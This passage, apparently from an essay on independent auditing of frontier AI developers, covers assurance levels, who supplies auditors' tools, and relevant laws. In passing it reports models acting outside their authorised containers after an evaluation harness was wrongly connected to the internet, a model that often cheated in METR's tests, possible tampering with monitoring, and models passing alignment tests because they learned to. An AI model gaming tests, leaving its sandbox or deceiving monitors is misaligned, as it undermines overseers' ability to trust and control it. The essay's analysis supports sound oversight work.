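Outsiders without such an arrangement may get much less. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August with questions about the incidents. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he asked for, fully answered most of his questions, or addressed how often internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers.

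These incidents also complicate the case for independent tools, because all four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. An evaluator's own harness can therefore fail too, and may harm people who have nothing to do with the audit. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic now applies its security practices in full to partners that run hacking evaluations of its less restricted models on their own harnesses. That seems reasonable after what happened, but it also gives the developer more say over how outsiders test its models.

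### Tools that a model wrote

Assessors increasingly use AI models for the laborious parts of their work. METR used most of its free tokens from Anthropic to analyse data, and an OpenAI model did most of the reading in the Hugging Face investigation. In both cases, the company being assessed supplied the AI as well as the records.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, so an auditor has good reason to check such a model's work. If she asks one to write a program that searches logs for missing sessions, the program might run without errors and still overlook some.

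The weakness would be in the program's source, so rebuilding it with another compiler would not help. Somebody has to read the code or test it on records with known answers. The auditor could also have another developer's model write the same program and compare the results. This would be more useful than asking the same model twice, although models from different companies may still miss the same problems.

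### The four AI assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels (AALs) to indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. At higher levels, audits take longer and auditors accept less of what the company says on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors do or receive | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Test one system through an API and take most company statements at face value | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
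| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months | Repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, interview staff and read internal documents | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Have full access to models and can examine any part of the company, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
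| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Make unannounced inspections, check hardware and try to defeat their own verification methods | Completely new ways of cheating, or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose, very uncertain estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but that with significant investment soon, AAL-3 might possibly be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

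METR's study at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including a long duration, interviews and internal data. But it covered only one question, and METR did not repeat Anthropic's benchmarks on the unreleased models. At AAL-2, auditors should also confirm that the model they examine is the one the company has deployed, for example by comparing statistical signatures of the two.

AAL-3 assumes that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. The monitoring would be part of the audit, but it would presumably have to draw data from the audited company's systems. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that outside testing found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. An auditor would be unwise to assume that a new system works as intended when nobody has tried to defeat it. Brundage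 and colleagues seem to agree, since they accept that a very skeptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

AAL-4 is the only level that deals directly with who supplies the tools. It requires formally verified, open-source software for recording where models and data came from, and several audit teams with "no shared dependencies". The second requirement resembles Wheeler's use of an unrelated compiler, because a fault or backdoor in one team's tools should not affect another's. It may be impossible to meet literally, since two teams that examine the same NVIDIA cluster would share its drivers, and two teams that read the same log would share whatever produced it. Brundage and colleagues don't define how separate the teams must be.

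The verified software would also cover only part of the pipeline. It could protect the record of a training run, but it wouldn't show that the training code or the evaluation harness was sound. The auditors would still need to know that the executable on the company's machines matched the verified source. Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling would be most useful here, because the software would be open and much smaller than a whole AI toolchain.

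The main obstacles seem to be missing source code, the need for the company's permission, and some techniques that don't yet work at the scale of the largest models. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. If the packages in an AI pipeline failed to match as often as those on PyPI, one person might need more than a year to investigate the differences, but that is a modest expense in an audit that costs several million dollars a year.

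Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more basic objection to current talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because it learned during training to do well on such tests.

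Cotra's objection is convincing for broad conclusions about risk, because experts would dispute what a number means even if a fully independent harness produced it. The objection is weaker against narrower claims, such as that a log is complete or that a company used the model it named. Auditors could usefully check those claims now, while researchers argue about the larger questions.

### What the law asks for

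Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

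Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice. Access may count as appropriate if it follows best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes.

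Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of these standards:

- For best practice, evaluators query the model, see its outputs and receive minimal information.
- For the state of the art, they also see some of the model's internal values and receive substantial information.
- For more innovative processes, they have full access to the model's internals, can fine-tune it and receive comprehensive information.

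None of these rules appears to address who supplies the auditor's tools. Legal independence requirements usually concern money and control, so an auditor could meet one and still run the company's harness on the company's logs. Even the levels Charnock and colleagues propose describe only the model access, information and time that evaluators get.

The time allowed for an evaluation may affect which tools the evaluator uses. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An organisation that maintains its own framework, as AISI does with Inspect, can start at once. An evaluator without its own framework and with only a few days will probably use whatever software already works with the model, which may well be the developer's.
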